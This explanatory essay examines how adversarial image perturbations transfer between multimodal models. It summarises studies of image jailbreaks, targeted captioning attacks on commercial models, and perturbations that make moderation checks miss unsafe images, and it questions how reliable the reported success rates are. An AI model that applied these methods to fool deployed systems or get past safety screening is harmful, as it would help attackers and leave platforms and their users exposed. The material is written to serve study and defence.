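# Why it is still hard to explain how adversarial attacks transfer between multimodal models

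## What is a transfer attack, and what would count as explaining one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model fail. Sound and text can also be perturbed, but most of this research on multimodal models concerns images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulated 65 studies, of which 58 involved images or video. A transfer attack takes a perturbation computed on one model and tries it on a second model, which may or may not fail too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both outcomes among small image classifiers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), wrote that researchers were still attempting to understand why attacks transfer.

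In a hypothetical transfer attack, a second-hand marketplace uses a model to write descriptions of items from sellers' photographs. An attacker downloads a different model and uses it to compute a faint change, or perturbation, to a photograph of a bicycle so that the downloaded model describes a motorcycle. When the attacker uploads the altered photograph, the marketplace's model also writes "motorcycle". The downloaded model, on which the perturbation is computed, is called the surrogate, and the marketplace's model, on which it is then tried, is called the victim.

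### Budgets, goals and access

A perturbation counts as small if it stays within a perturbation budget, the largest change that an experiment allows. Researchers write the budget as epsilon (ε) and measure it with a norm, a rule that turns many pixel changes into one number. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 under this norm lets every value change by up to 4. A value of 120, for example, could end anywhere from 116 to 124. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget equal to the smallest step that such an image can record, which was enough to change a classifier's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)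 reproduces this example.

Another norm, L0, counts how many values changed, not by how much, so a perturbation can be tiny under it even when a few pixels turn from black to white. An epsilon therefore means little without its norm, and transfer rates measured under different budgets are hard to compare.

The damage from an adversarial perturbation comes from its direction, which the attacker computes, and not from its size alone. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations computed for a particular classifier, with about a sixteenth of the noise's strength, reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero.

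To find the perturbation δ, the attacker uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. If x is the image and F is the model, the perturbed image produces the output F(x + δ). An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, so the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximizes the loss between F(x + δ) and the true answer. A targeted attack requires one particular wrong output, so the attacker instead minimizes the loss between F(x + δ) and that output. If the marketplace's model had described the bicycle as a sofa, the attack would have transferred by the untargeted criterion but failed by the targeted one.

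Computing δ efficiently requires the model's gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel affects the loss. An attacker can calculate it directly only with access to the model's internals. NIST calls access white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defences, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access is in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A transfer attack combines white-box access to the surrogate with black-box access to the victim, and in its purest form sends the victim no trial queries. Black-box access is a common assumption in the multimodal literature. Of the 65 studies in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest were grey-box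 or mixed. Not all of the 36 relied on transfer, since a black-box attacker can also find a perturbation through repeated queries.

The transfer rate is the share of perturbations computed on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim, under a stated success criterion. The rate depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the victim. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations computed on a small two-layer network made a simple linear classifier err on 28.9% of images, while perturbations computed on that classifier made the network err on only 2%. The rate also needs to be compared with the victim's error rate on unaltered images. Another linear classifier in the same experiments, deliberately constrained very heavily, erred on 22.7% of images perturbed for a less constrained one, but it already erred on 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so little of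 the 22.7% can be attributed to transfer.

### How an image passes through a multimodal model

A multimodal model has more parts than an image classifier, whose only output is a label, and a perturbation can succeed or fail in any of those parts. The most studied layout is the adapter-style model, which joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model through a small network called the projector. LLaVA, an openly available family of such models, is the standard example. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single linear layer as the projector, and version 1.5 uses a two-layer network.

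Suppose that the bicycle photograph goes into LLaVA-1.5, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Software first makes the picture square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The vision encoder, which comes from a model called CLIP, divides it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and produces a vector for each, so that 576 vectors now stand for the photograph, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) sets out. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers. The projector converts each into a vector of 5,120 numbers, according to the description in *X-LLaVA* (2024), and 5,120 is the length that this language model uses for the word fragments, or tokens, of ordinary text. The language model then receives the 576 converted vectors together with the tokens of the user's question, and generates an answer token by token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*,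 write the whole path as

y = L(M(f(I)), T),

where I is the image, f the vision encoder, M the projector, L the language model, T the text of the question and y the answer.

The way developers train such a model matters for transfer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the basic LLaVA recipe, in which developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train the projector on captioned pictures until the language model can reproduce the captions from the projected vectors. Later they also adjust part of the language model, but leave the encoder unchanged. Two products from different companies can therefore contain encoders with identical weights. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders retain the adversarial weaknesses of their earlier training. An attacker who knows only that a product probably contains CLIP's encoder already has something close to white-box access to that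 part of the product.

Many adapter-style models use encoders other than CLIP's. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) names two that earlier models had adopted, SigLIP and DFN, and introduces a third. Models also prepare images differently. InternVL3.5 has the same general layout as LLaVA, but it takes images at 448 × 448 pixels and merges each group of four neighbouring vectors into one, so its language model receives 256 vectors, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. A perturbation tuned to one model's patch grid is resized and split into different patches when the other model processes it.

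Unlike the models that borrow its encoder, CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns a picture into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and the two interact only through their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. CLIP can pick the best of several captions for a photograph, but it has no language model to write one, and *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) attributes its poor results on questions about pictures to the lack of deeper interaction between image and text. Fused models such as ALBEF and TCL add that interaction. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) describes them as having an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs both enter a multimodal encoder, which produces one combined vector. A perturbation that moves CLIP's image vector changes the similarity score directly, whereas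 in a fused model the altered vector must still pass through a network that also receives the text.

Natively multimodal models train on several kinds of data together from an early stage. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use the term only for models trained from scratch on all their modalities, with no pretrained parts. Some of their models have no vision encoder. Instead, a single linear layer turns image patches into vectors, and one network processes images and text together from its first layer. Others have a vision encoder that is trained from scratch with the rest of the model.

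Outside that study, the label "native" is looser. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 as native although all three pass images through a vision encoder, and reports that this remains the dominant arrangement for image understanding. It also counts Qwen3-VL as native, whereas *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) cites that model as an example of joining separately pretrained parts, which it calls the prevailing method even as the field moves towards joint training. An attacker, or anyone trying to explain an attack, therefore learns little from knowing that a victim is "native". It is more useful to know whether the victim has a separate vision encoder and whether the surrogate has the same one.

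### The two-step condition

Many attacks on adapter-style models use only a vision encoder as the surrogate, without a language model. The attacker looks for the perturbation, within the budget, that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original image. To work on the victim, the perturbation must change the output of the victim's own encoder, and that change must then persist through the projector and the language model and alter the text. Zhang and colleagues separate these two requirements in a study of which image regions different models rely on.

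The first requirement holds because the language model in an adapter-style victim receives the picture only through the encoder's output, so a perturbation that doesn't change this output cannot affect the answer. The second requirement is less predictable. The encoder's output for the altered bicycle may change considerably, but the projector may discard the difference, or the language model may still have enough evidence from the wheels and handlebars to write "bicycle".

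Suppose that 60% of 1,000 perturbed photographs substantially change the victim's encoder output. If 30% of those 600 also change the description, 180 succeed, and the transfer rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. A second victim would have the same transfer rate if only 20% of the photographs substantially changed its encoder output but 90% of those changed the description. The transfer rates are equal, but the encoder and language model block different shares of the attacks in each victim, so an engineer who wanted to protect the first would learn little from studying the second.

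The split depends partly on the threshold researchers choose for the first step, because almost any perturbation moves an encoder's output a little. With a more lenient threshold, 900 of the 1,000 photographs might pass that step. The same 180 would still succeed, so the second step's rate would fall from 30% to 20%, while the overall rate would stay at 18%. The claim that most perturbations "reach" the encoder is therefore vague unless the researcher says how far the output had to move.

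A transfer attack also needs a criterion for success. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer differs from the correct one. This is easy to check when the answer is a label, but harder when it is a sentence, because two captions can differ in every word and both be right. The criterion also depends on the attacker's aim. A captioning attack needs only a wrong description, while an image jailbreak must make the model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, and the two have differed greatly in how well they transfer.

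The condition fits other designs less well. A CLIP-type victim has no language model that the change must persist through, because the similarity score is computed directly from the encoder's output. A natively multimodal victim without a vision encoder has no obvious boundary between the steps, so a researcher applying the condition has to choose a layer as the boundary.

### Three strengths of explanation

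Dividing the path into steps shows where to look for a cause of transfer, but it does not explain why 60% of the perturbations pass the first step rather than, say, 20%. Proposed explanations vary in how much they claim, and the stronger claims need more evidence, and evidence of different kinds.

The weakest kind of explanation is a correlation between transfer and some other factor. Suppose someone measures 40 pairs of models and finds higher transfer rates where the two encoders were trained on similar images. Even if the finding is solid, those pairs may also tend to share an architecture, an image resolution or a developer, and it would be unclear which of these matters. To establish a correlation, researchers have to show that the pattern holds across many pairs and is stronger than random noise and the victim's ordinary errors would produce.

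A predictive account lets researchers forecast which perturbations will transfer between which pairs of models. To test it, they record its forecasts for models that were not used to build it, and only then run the attack. The forecasts also have to be more accurate than a crude rule. If nine in ten perturbations fail against a certain victim, someone who always predicts failure is right 90% of the time without understanding anything about transfer. For adapter-style models, the crude rule would be that perturbations transfer when the surrogate and victim share an encoder and fail otherwise.

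A causal account of transfer identifies a component that, when changed, switches transfer on or off. In an early experiment on classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training images. They divided the training images of handwritten digits into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each. A relatively large fraction of the perturbations computed on one network still fooled a network trained on the other half. Transfer therefore does not require shared training images, but both halves came from the same source, and the experiment left open whether that mattered.

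Such tests are harder on a multimodal model. An engineer who suspects the encoder in the marketplace's model could replace it with a different one and see whether the word "motorcycle" disappears. But a projector fits only the encoder it was trained with, so the engineer has to retrain the projector too, which changes two components at once. The new model must also describe unaltered photographs as well as the old one did, because an attack could fail on a generally damaged model even if the encoder wasn't the reason it transferred. A convincing result would include a comparison in which the engineer retrains the projector but keeps the old encoder, and the attack still works. The result would be more convincing if putting the old encoder back made the attack work again.

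A measure of similarity between two models might forecast transfer well without contributing to it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm but holding the needle still does not prevent one. Conversely, an experimenter might block transfer between two models by altering a particular layer, yet be unable to predict which layer will matter in the next pair. Every proposed explanation of transfer should therefore be tested in three separate ways: whether its factor accompanies transfer, whether the factor forecasts transfer in new cases, and whether altering the factor changes the outcome.

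## Which attacks transfer between multimodal models, and how reliable are the measurements?

Perturbations that make a model describe the wrong scene now transfer to many commercial models whose internals are secret, but image jailbreaks have mostly worked only on the models that researchers used to compute them. An explanation of transfer has to fit both results, and the measurements behind them vary with the success criterion, the sample of images and the laboratory.

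Researchers had seen uneven transfer before chat-style models became the usual targets. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied CLIP and fused models such as ALBEF and TCL, and found that existing attacks were much weaker on an unseen model than on the one they were crafted on.

### Jailbreaks that work on one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and evaluated more than 40 openly available models that read images and write text, 18 of which they released themselves. They mainly used Prismatic, a collection of adapter-style models that differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data, which lets researchers compare models that share one part and differ in another.

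For each attack, the researchers took a list of harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, and adjusted a single image until the attacked model gave those answers a high probability. In symbols, they minimized

L(x) = −Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(aₙ | qₙ, x),

where x is the image, qₙ a request, aₙ the compliant answer to it, and pₘ the probability that the attacked model m assigns to that answer. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored the victims' answers for being both harmful and useful to the person asking.

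Thirty models served as surrogates, one at a time. Every image jailbroke its own surrogate, and models with safety training took about as long to jailbreak as models without it. No image transferred to any other model, even when the surrogate and the victim shared a vision encoder or a language model. A shared encoder is therefore not enough for jailbreaks to transfer.

With image classifiers, attackers often improve transfer by computing one perturbation on several surrogates at once, so that it cannot depend on the quirks of any one model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used to compute it, but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

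The researchers then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four models that began training with identical weights. All four had the same encoder, language model and random starting values in the projector. One was trained on a basic dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An attack image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%, so if that is taken as the maximum, the transferred image achieved roughly 35–60% of the possible increase.

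Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers computed an attack image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tested it on later versions of the same model. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

One change in the training procedure blocked transfer. Developers can train a model in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together, as in the LLaVA recipe, or they can skip the first stage. An adversarial image computed on a one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage version, although both had started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the joint training. They infer that the way the encoder's output enters the language model matters a great deal for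 transfer. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one kind of change to one model.

In a last experiment, the researchers computed images on up to eight close relatives of a chosen victim model. Transfer improved as the group grew from one to two to eight, and with eight the score came close to its maximum, except when the victim was the two-stage model, where the images again failed completely. The researchers call the successful groups "highly similar" to the victim but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of this. Without one, nobody can use the finding to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer between two new models.

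Images can also jailbreak natively multimodal models. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) jailbroke Chameleon, a model that converts an image into discrete tokens before processing it together with text. This conversion blocks the gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation while they computed the image. They had full access to Chameleon, so their success does not show how well such images would transfer to a different model.

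Attacks on guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a model, also transferred poorly in a 2026 study. They succeeded in 75.6–85.9% of cases on the attacked guardrail and in 0.7–3.7% on others.

### Wrong descriptions that reach commercial models

Results for captioning attacks are very different. In the usual targeted version, the attacker perturbs a source photograph until several public vision encoders represent it much as they represent an unrelated target photograph. The attacker then asks a commercial model to describe the perturbed photograph. If the source shows a bicycle and the target a harbour, the attack succeeds when the model describes a harbour.

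*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MPCAttack, which combines encoders trained in different ways. The attack succeeded on 78.4% of images against GPT-4o, 88.0% against GPT-5 and 78.9% against Gemini 2.0, but on only 8.2% against Claude 3.5.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only CLIP models as surrogates in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Their attack used several late layers of these models, whereas earlier attacks had used only the last layer. Its average transfer rate across ten commercial models was 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok.

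The most recent tests, from August 2026, are in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Their attack matches small regions of the source and target photographs as well as the whole images. Its average success rate was 75.0% on the six commercial models in the main comparison and 66.7% on five newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, which was new that summer. The following table gives the rates that Jia and colleagues measured for their own attack and for MPCAttack, using 1,000 pairs of photographs per model.

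| Victim model | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. MPCAttack succeeded on 88.0% of images against GPT-5 when Li and colleagues tested it, but on at most 31.5% against the three GPT-5.6 models. Against Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 8.2% on Claude 3.5 to 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. Different laboratories produced the older and newer figures, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large. Something in the models or in how they handle images probably changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was the vision encoder, the resizing of images,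 or training meant to resist attacks.

The attacks also affect tasks other than image description. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs, and the average accuracy score fell from 60.7% on unaltered photographs to 16.1% on perturbed ones. They also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained violence or other unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before perturbation and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In several failures, the models' explanations described harmless scenes, such as a decorated kitchen.

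More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered without a reasoning phase and on 70% when it used high reasoning effort. One possible reason is that a model that misperceives an image then reasons carefully about the wrong scene.

A claim about how often a commercial model can be fooled is incomplete without the perturbation budget, and most of these rates come from attacks with a fairly large one. The main experiments by Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 under the maximum norm, which allows each colour value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget, their attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. On Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it fell from 79.7% to 25.0%.

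### Why the two records are hard to compare

Attacks on perception may transfer more easily than attacks on refusal, but the jailbreak and captioning experiments also differ in several other ways, any of which could explain the difference in their results.

Schaeffer and colleagues computed their jailbreak images using complete models, from input pixels to output text. The captioning attacks mainly used the representations inside vision encoders, and the victim's own language model then put the altered representation into words. Jailbreaking was also harder because one image had to work with many different requests, whereas a captioning attack computes a new perturbation for each pair of photographs.

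The limits on how much the attacks could change an image also differed. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how many images an attacker could choose from by letting every colour value take any of its 256 levels, which suggests that they did not restrict the attack to small perturbations. If so, the jailbreaks failed to transfer even though they could change the image far more than the captioning attacks could. This counts against the idea that a larger change is always enough for transfer.

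An attack can have harmful consequences without being a jailbreak. Nie and colleagues used transferred attacks to make commercial models call a violent photograph safe, which is a serious safety error. But the attack only had to hide what the photograph showed. The model could then follow its safety rules correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because it was applying them to the wrong scene. A jailbreak has to change how the model responds to a request it has understood.

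Using several surrogates also had different effects. For captioning, Nie and colleagues achieved an average rate of 81.4% with three CLIP surrogates and as low as 60.0% with fewer. For jailbreaks, eight surrogates were no better than one unless they were closely related to the victim. One proposed explanation for the whole contrast is that attacks transfer when they act on input that all models receive in the same form, and fail to transfer when they act on one model's internal representation. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to compute both kinds of attack on the same surrogates, with the same budget, and test them on the same victims.

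### Errors that the attack did not cause

A transfer rate can mislead even within a single kind of attack, because it can include errors the victim model made before the attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adopts the untargeted criterion, which counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Suppose a victim correctly labels 771 of 1,000 photographs before an attack and 770 after it. By this criterion, the attack would succeed on 230 photographs, or 23%. But the victim had already mislabelled 229 photographs before the attack, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

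Subtracting the two error rates removes most of this problem, but it can hide changes that cancel out. If the attack made the victim mislabel 40 photographs it had labelled correctly before, while 39 others changed from wrong to right, the difference would still be one photograph. A better measure is how many of the 771 photographs that the victim labelled correctly at first it now gets wrong. Here that would be 40 in 771, or about 5%. To judge whether the attack caused these errors, a researcher would repeat the test with random noise of the same size.

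The baseline also matters in the 2026 experiments. In the moderation test by Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 23.7% of the unsafe images before they were perturbed and 90.9% afterwards, so the attack accounts for a rise of about 67 percentage points. In the question-answering test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of only 45.2% on unaltered photographs and 7.4% under attack. Its error rate under attack was therefore 92.6%, but the attack accounts for only 37.8 percentage points of that.

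This mistake affects targeted captioning attacks less, because a model that makes an ordinary error is unlikely to happen to describe the target photograph. The weakest attack that Nie and colleagues tested, an older method called Chain of Attack, succeeded 0.6% of the time on average across the ten commercial models. The scoring procedure therefore rarely counts an unrelated description as a success, and coincidence explains very little of an 80% success rate.

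Untargeted captioning results need more careful interpretation. Li and colleagues asked the victim model to describe the original and perturbed photographs, and counted a success when the descriptions differed enough in meaning. Against Claude 3.5, Chain of Attack had a targeted success rate of 0.1% but an untargeted rate of 36.1%. Which model appears more fragile also depends on the attack. Chain of Attack's untargeted rate was only 5.1% against GPT-5, but MPCAttack, which was far stronger overall, had an untargeted rate of 66.7% against Claude 3.5 and 99.2% against GPT-5.

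Claude 3.5 may have varied its descriptions more from one request to the next, or it may have been more sensitive to any disturbance. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could ask it for two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph and score them in the same way. If a third of those pairs also counted as different, the 36.1% would be almost no evidence of the attack's effect.

### Language models as judges

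Researchers have the victim model describe both the perturbed photograph and the target photograph, then have a language model rate how similar in meaning the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues count a rating of at least 0.5 as a success, while Nie and colleagues require more than 0.5. This difference can affect the results because language models often give round numbers, and a rating of exactly 0.5 counts as a success only for Jia and colleagues.

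Nie and colleagues instruct the judge to give most weight to the main subject and ignore small differences. Descriptions with the same subject but missing details can score between 0.5 and 0.7. In one of their examples, the source photograph showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Several victim models described sheep in a truck or trailer, and some mentioned the brand name on the boat. One called the picture surreal and digitally manipulated. A judge can reasonably count such answers as successes because they mention sheep, even though the answers also reflect parts of the original picture and, in one case, the manipulation.

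When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 towards 0.9, the success rates fell, and many came close to zero at the strictest settings. Their attack still succeeded more often than an older one at most thresholds. The threshold therefore affects the absolute rate much more than the comparison between the two attacks. An engineer who wants to know how often a deployed model will completely misdescribe an image would need to look at the answers as well as the rate at 0.5.

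The judge receives only the texts. If a victim describes the target photograph vaguely, for instance as people outdoors, a vague description of the perturbed photograph will match it more easily. So a model that writes detailed descriptions may appear more robust than a terse model that perceives the images the same way. Jia and colleagues limit this effect by asking every victim for a description of no more than 25 words.

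The jailbreak experiments also depended on a judge, whose scores are not directly comparable with captioning rates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some models had harmfulness scores of 15% or 30% without an attack, so a score of 40% could mean a large effect on one model and a small effect on another. They also measured the probability that each victim assigned to the compliant answers, which does not depend on a judge. On the three models with extra training data, this second measure improved only slightly, even where the judge's scores had risen to between 40% and 60%.

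### Samples and laboratories

Jia and colleagues ran their main comparison on 1,000 pairs of photographs and tested their design choices on 100 pairs. The same attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 81.0% of the 100 pairs and on 67.2% of the 1,000. If the true rate is 67.2%, random samples of 100 should typically differ from it by about

√(0.672 × 0.328 / 100) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. The actual difference of 13.8 points is almost three times as large.

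The 100 pairs were probably easier than average for every attack. Averaged over six commercial models, MPCAttack's success rate was 69.0% on the small sample and 58.9% on the large one, while the attack by Jia and colleagues had rates of 85.5% and 75.0%. The researchers chose several of their attack's settings by its success on the 100 pairs, but that would not explain why rival attacks also did better on them. Comparisons within the small sample may still be sound, but its absolute rates are too high.

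The smaller budgets may also have been tested on a different sample. The rates that Nie and colleagues report for individual models at 8/255 and 12/255 are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 pairs, whereas those at 16/255 have decimals. If the samples did differ, easier or harder photographs could explain part of the apparent effect of the budget, but probably not all of the fall from 81.4% to 47.7%.

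Differences between laboratories are just as large. Jia et al. and Nie et al. both tested the earlier methods MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 on three of the same commercial models. They took their source photographs from the same public competition and their targets from the same public collection, and both used a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Victim model | Jia and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
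| MPCAttack | GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| MPCAttack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| MPCAttack | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| M-Attack-v2 | GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| M-Attack-v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 76.4% |
| M-Attack-v2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 66.7% |

Nie and colleagues obtained the higher rate in every row, although their threshold is slightly stricter. Both groups list the same five surrogates for MPCAttack, so the surrogates can't explain the gap for that attack. The remaining possible causes include the choice of target photographs, the judge and its instructions, software details, and changes in the victim models between the two sets of tests.

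Published results for the same attack on the same model differ by up to 16 points, so readers cannot rank the new attacks by comparing papers. Nie and colleagues report higher success rates for their attack on all three shared victim models than Jia and colleagues report for theirs. But the order changes on two of the three when each attack is measured by its lead over MPCAttack in the same laboratory. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nie and colleagues' attack led MPCAttack by 4.9 points, and Jia and colleagues' attack led it by 12.3. Each group also had an interest in the success of its own method. An independent laboratory could settle the order by running both attacks on the same photographs with the same judge.

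### Closed models with changing versions and unknown parts

A commercial model's name does not always identify the version that researchers tested. In their results, Nie and colleagues use "Gemini 3.1" for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive version, and "Claude 4.6" for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their main results refer to Grok 4.3, but their list of exact model identifiers contains a version of Grok 4.1, so it is unclear which Grok model the 85.7% rate belongs to.

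Even an exact model identifier does not fully specify the system being tested. Nie and colleagues queried the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and they warn that provider updates can change the answers. A provider could change how it resizes images without announcing a new model. If an attack worked in May and failed in August, the researcher would not know whether the model had become more robust or the image had just been resized differently. Keeping the raw answers and their dates at least lets others check what the model wrote at the time.

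A deeper problem for explaining transfer is that companies do not publish enough about their closed models to show where the image encoders came from. If a commercial model contains CLIP's encoder, or one trained to imitate it, it is unsurprising that perturbations computed on CLIP succeed. If the company trained its own encoder on different images, the same success rate would be evidence that separately developed models share a weakness. A high transfer rate on a closed model is therefore good evidence of risk, but it does little to identify the cause.

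Several of the ten models that Nie and colleagues group as commercial, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, so researchers can inspect their encoders. Researchers also need to check whether open models are related to the surrogates. Jia and colleagues had rates of 91.0% and 87.1% on two large InternVL3 models, but their surrogates included a small InternVL3 model, so the rates may partly reflect the family connection. Nie and colleagues used only CLIP surrogates and still had a rate of 90.4% on the later InternVL3.5, which makes the family connection less likely to explain the whole result. A full test would compare victims whose encoders share no known training history with the surrogates.

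### What a failed transfer can show

A successful attack proves that transfer is possible under the stated conditions, but a failed attack shows only that one method failed. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the older Chain of Attack succeeded on none of 1,000 pairs against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the trials were independent, a standard statistical rule implies that its true success rate is probably below 0.3%. Yet their own attack succeeded on 80.9% of pairs against the same model. A researcher with only Chain of Attack would have measured its failure precisely and wrongly concluded that the model resists transfer attacks.

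MPCAttack's low success rate on Claude 3.5 raises the same doubt. The model may have resisted attacks based on public encoders, or a better attack might have succeeded. To call a model robust, researchers would need to show that several strong, different methods fail, and that their success rates level off as attackers put in more effort.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say that limited computing resources kept them from trying more sophisticated methods. They suggest that their method may have been too weak because an image can vary in far more ways than a short text. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, whereas an image of the size they used has roughly 10 to the power of two million. The search can therefore find an image that exploits the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding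 a weakness that other models share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models together was no harder than jailbreaking one.

If they are right, attackers should get better transfer by restricting the image or by making it work under more varied conditions. The captioning experiments give some support to the second idea. Nie and colleagues randomly disabled parts of their surrogates while computing each perturbation, and without this step their average rate fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. To test the idea on jailbreaks, researchers could apply the same kind of variation to the models that Schaeffer and colleagues used, including the two-stage model on which all of their transferred images had failed.

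## What did research on image classifiers explain, and how much of it carries over?

Between 2014 and 2021, researchers proposed several explanations of why perturbations transfer between image classifiers. Together they give good reasons why transfer is common among models that learn the same task from similar data, but they are much less useful for predicting which perturbations will fool which model. Most of the evidence comes from small images with two or ten possible labels, and multimodal models differ from this setting in several ways.

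### Small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial perturbations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. The output of a linear model is w·x, the sum of all input values after each has been multiplied by its weight, so a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. With n values and an average weight size of m, the output rises by

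ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value can change by up to 4/255 and the weights of a linear model have an average magnitude of 0.001, a computed perturbation can raise the output by about 2.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, they typically move the output by only about 0.006, or 388 times less. The advantage of a computed perturbation over noise grows with the number of pixels.

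Neural networks are nonlinear, but developers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the loss in place of the weights and moved every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness scale, this single step made a network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits.

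On the linear view, a perturbation can fool a second model if it points even partly along that model's gradient and is large enough. This doesn't explain why two models often assign the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that ordinary networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they computed perturbations on a deep network and tried them on two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only near points it has learned.

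When the linear classifier and the deep network both misread a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the deep network did so 54.3% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the labels would match about 11% of the time. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports the hypothesis, but the RBF network's agreement is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues took it as a sign that the RBF network is also partly linear, though there could be another cause. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every transferred error.

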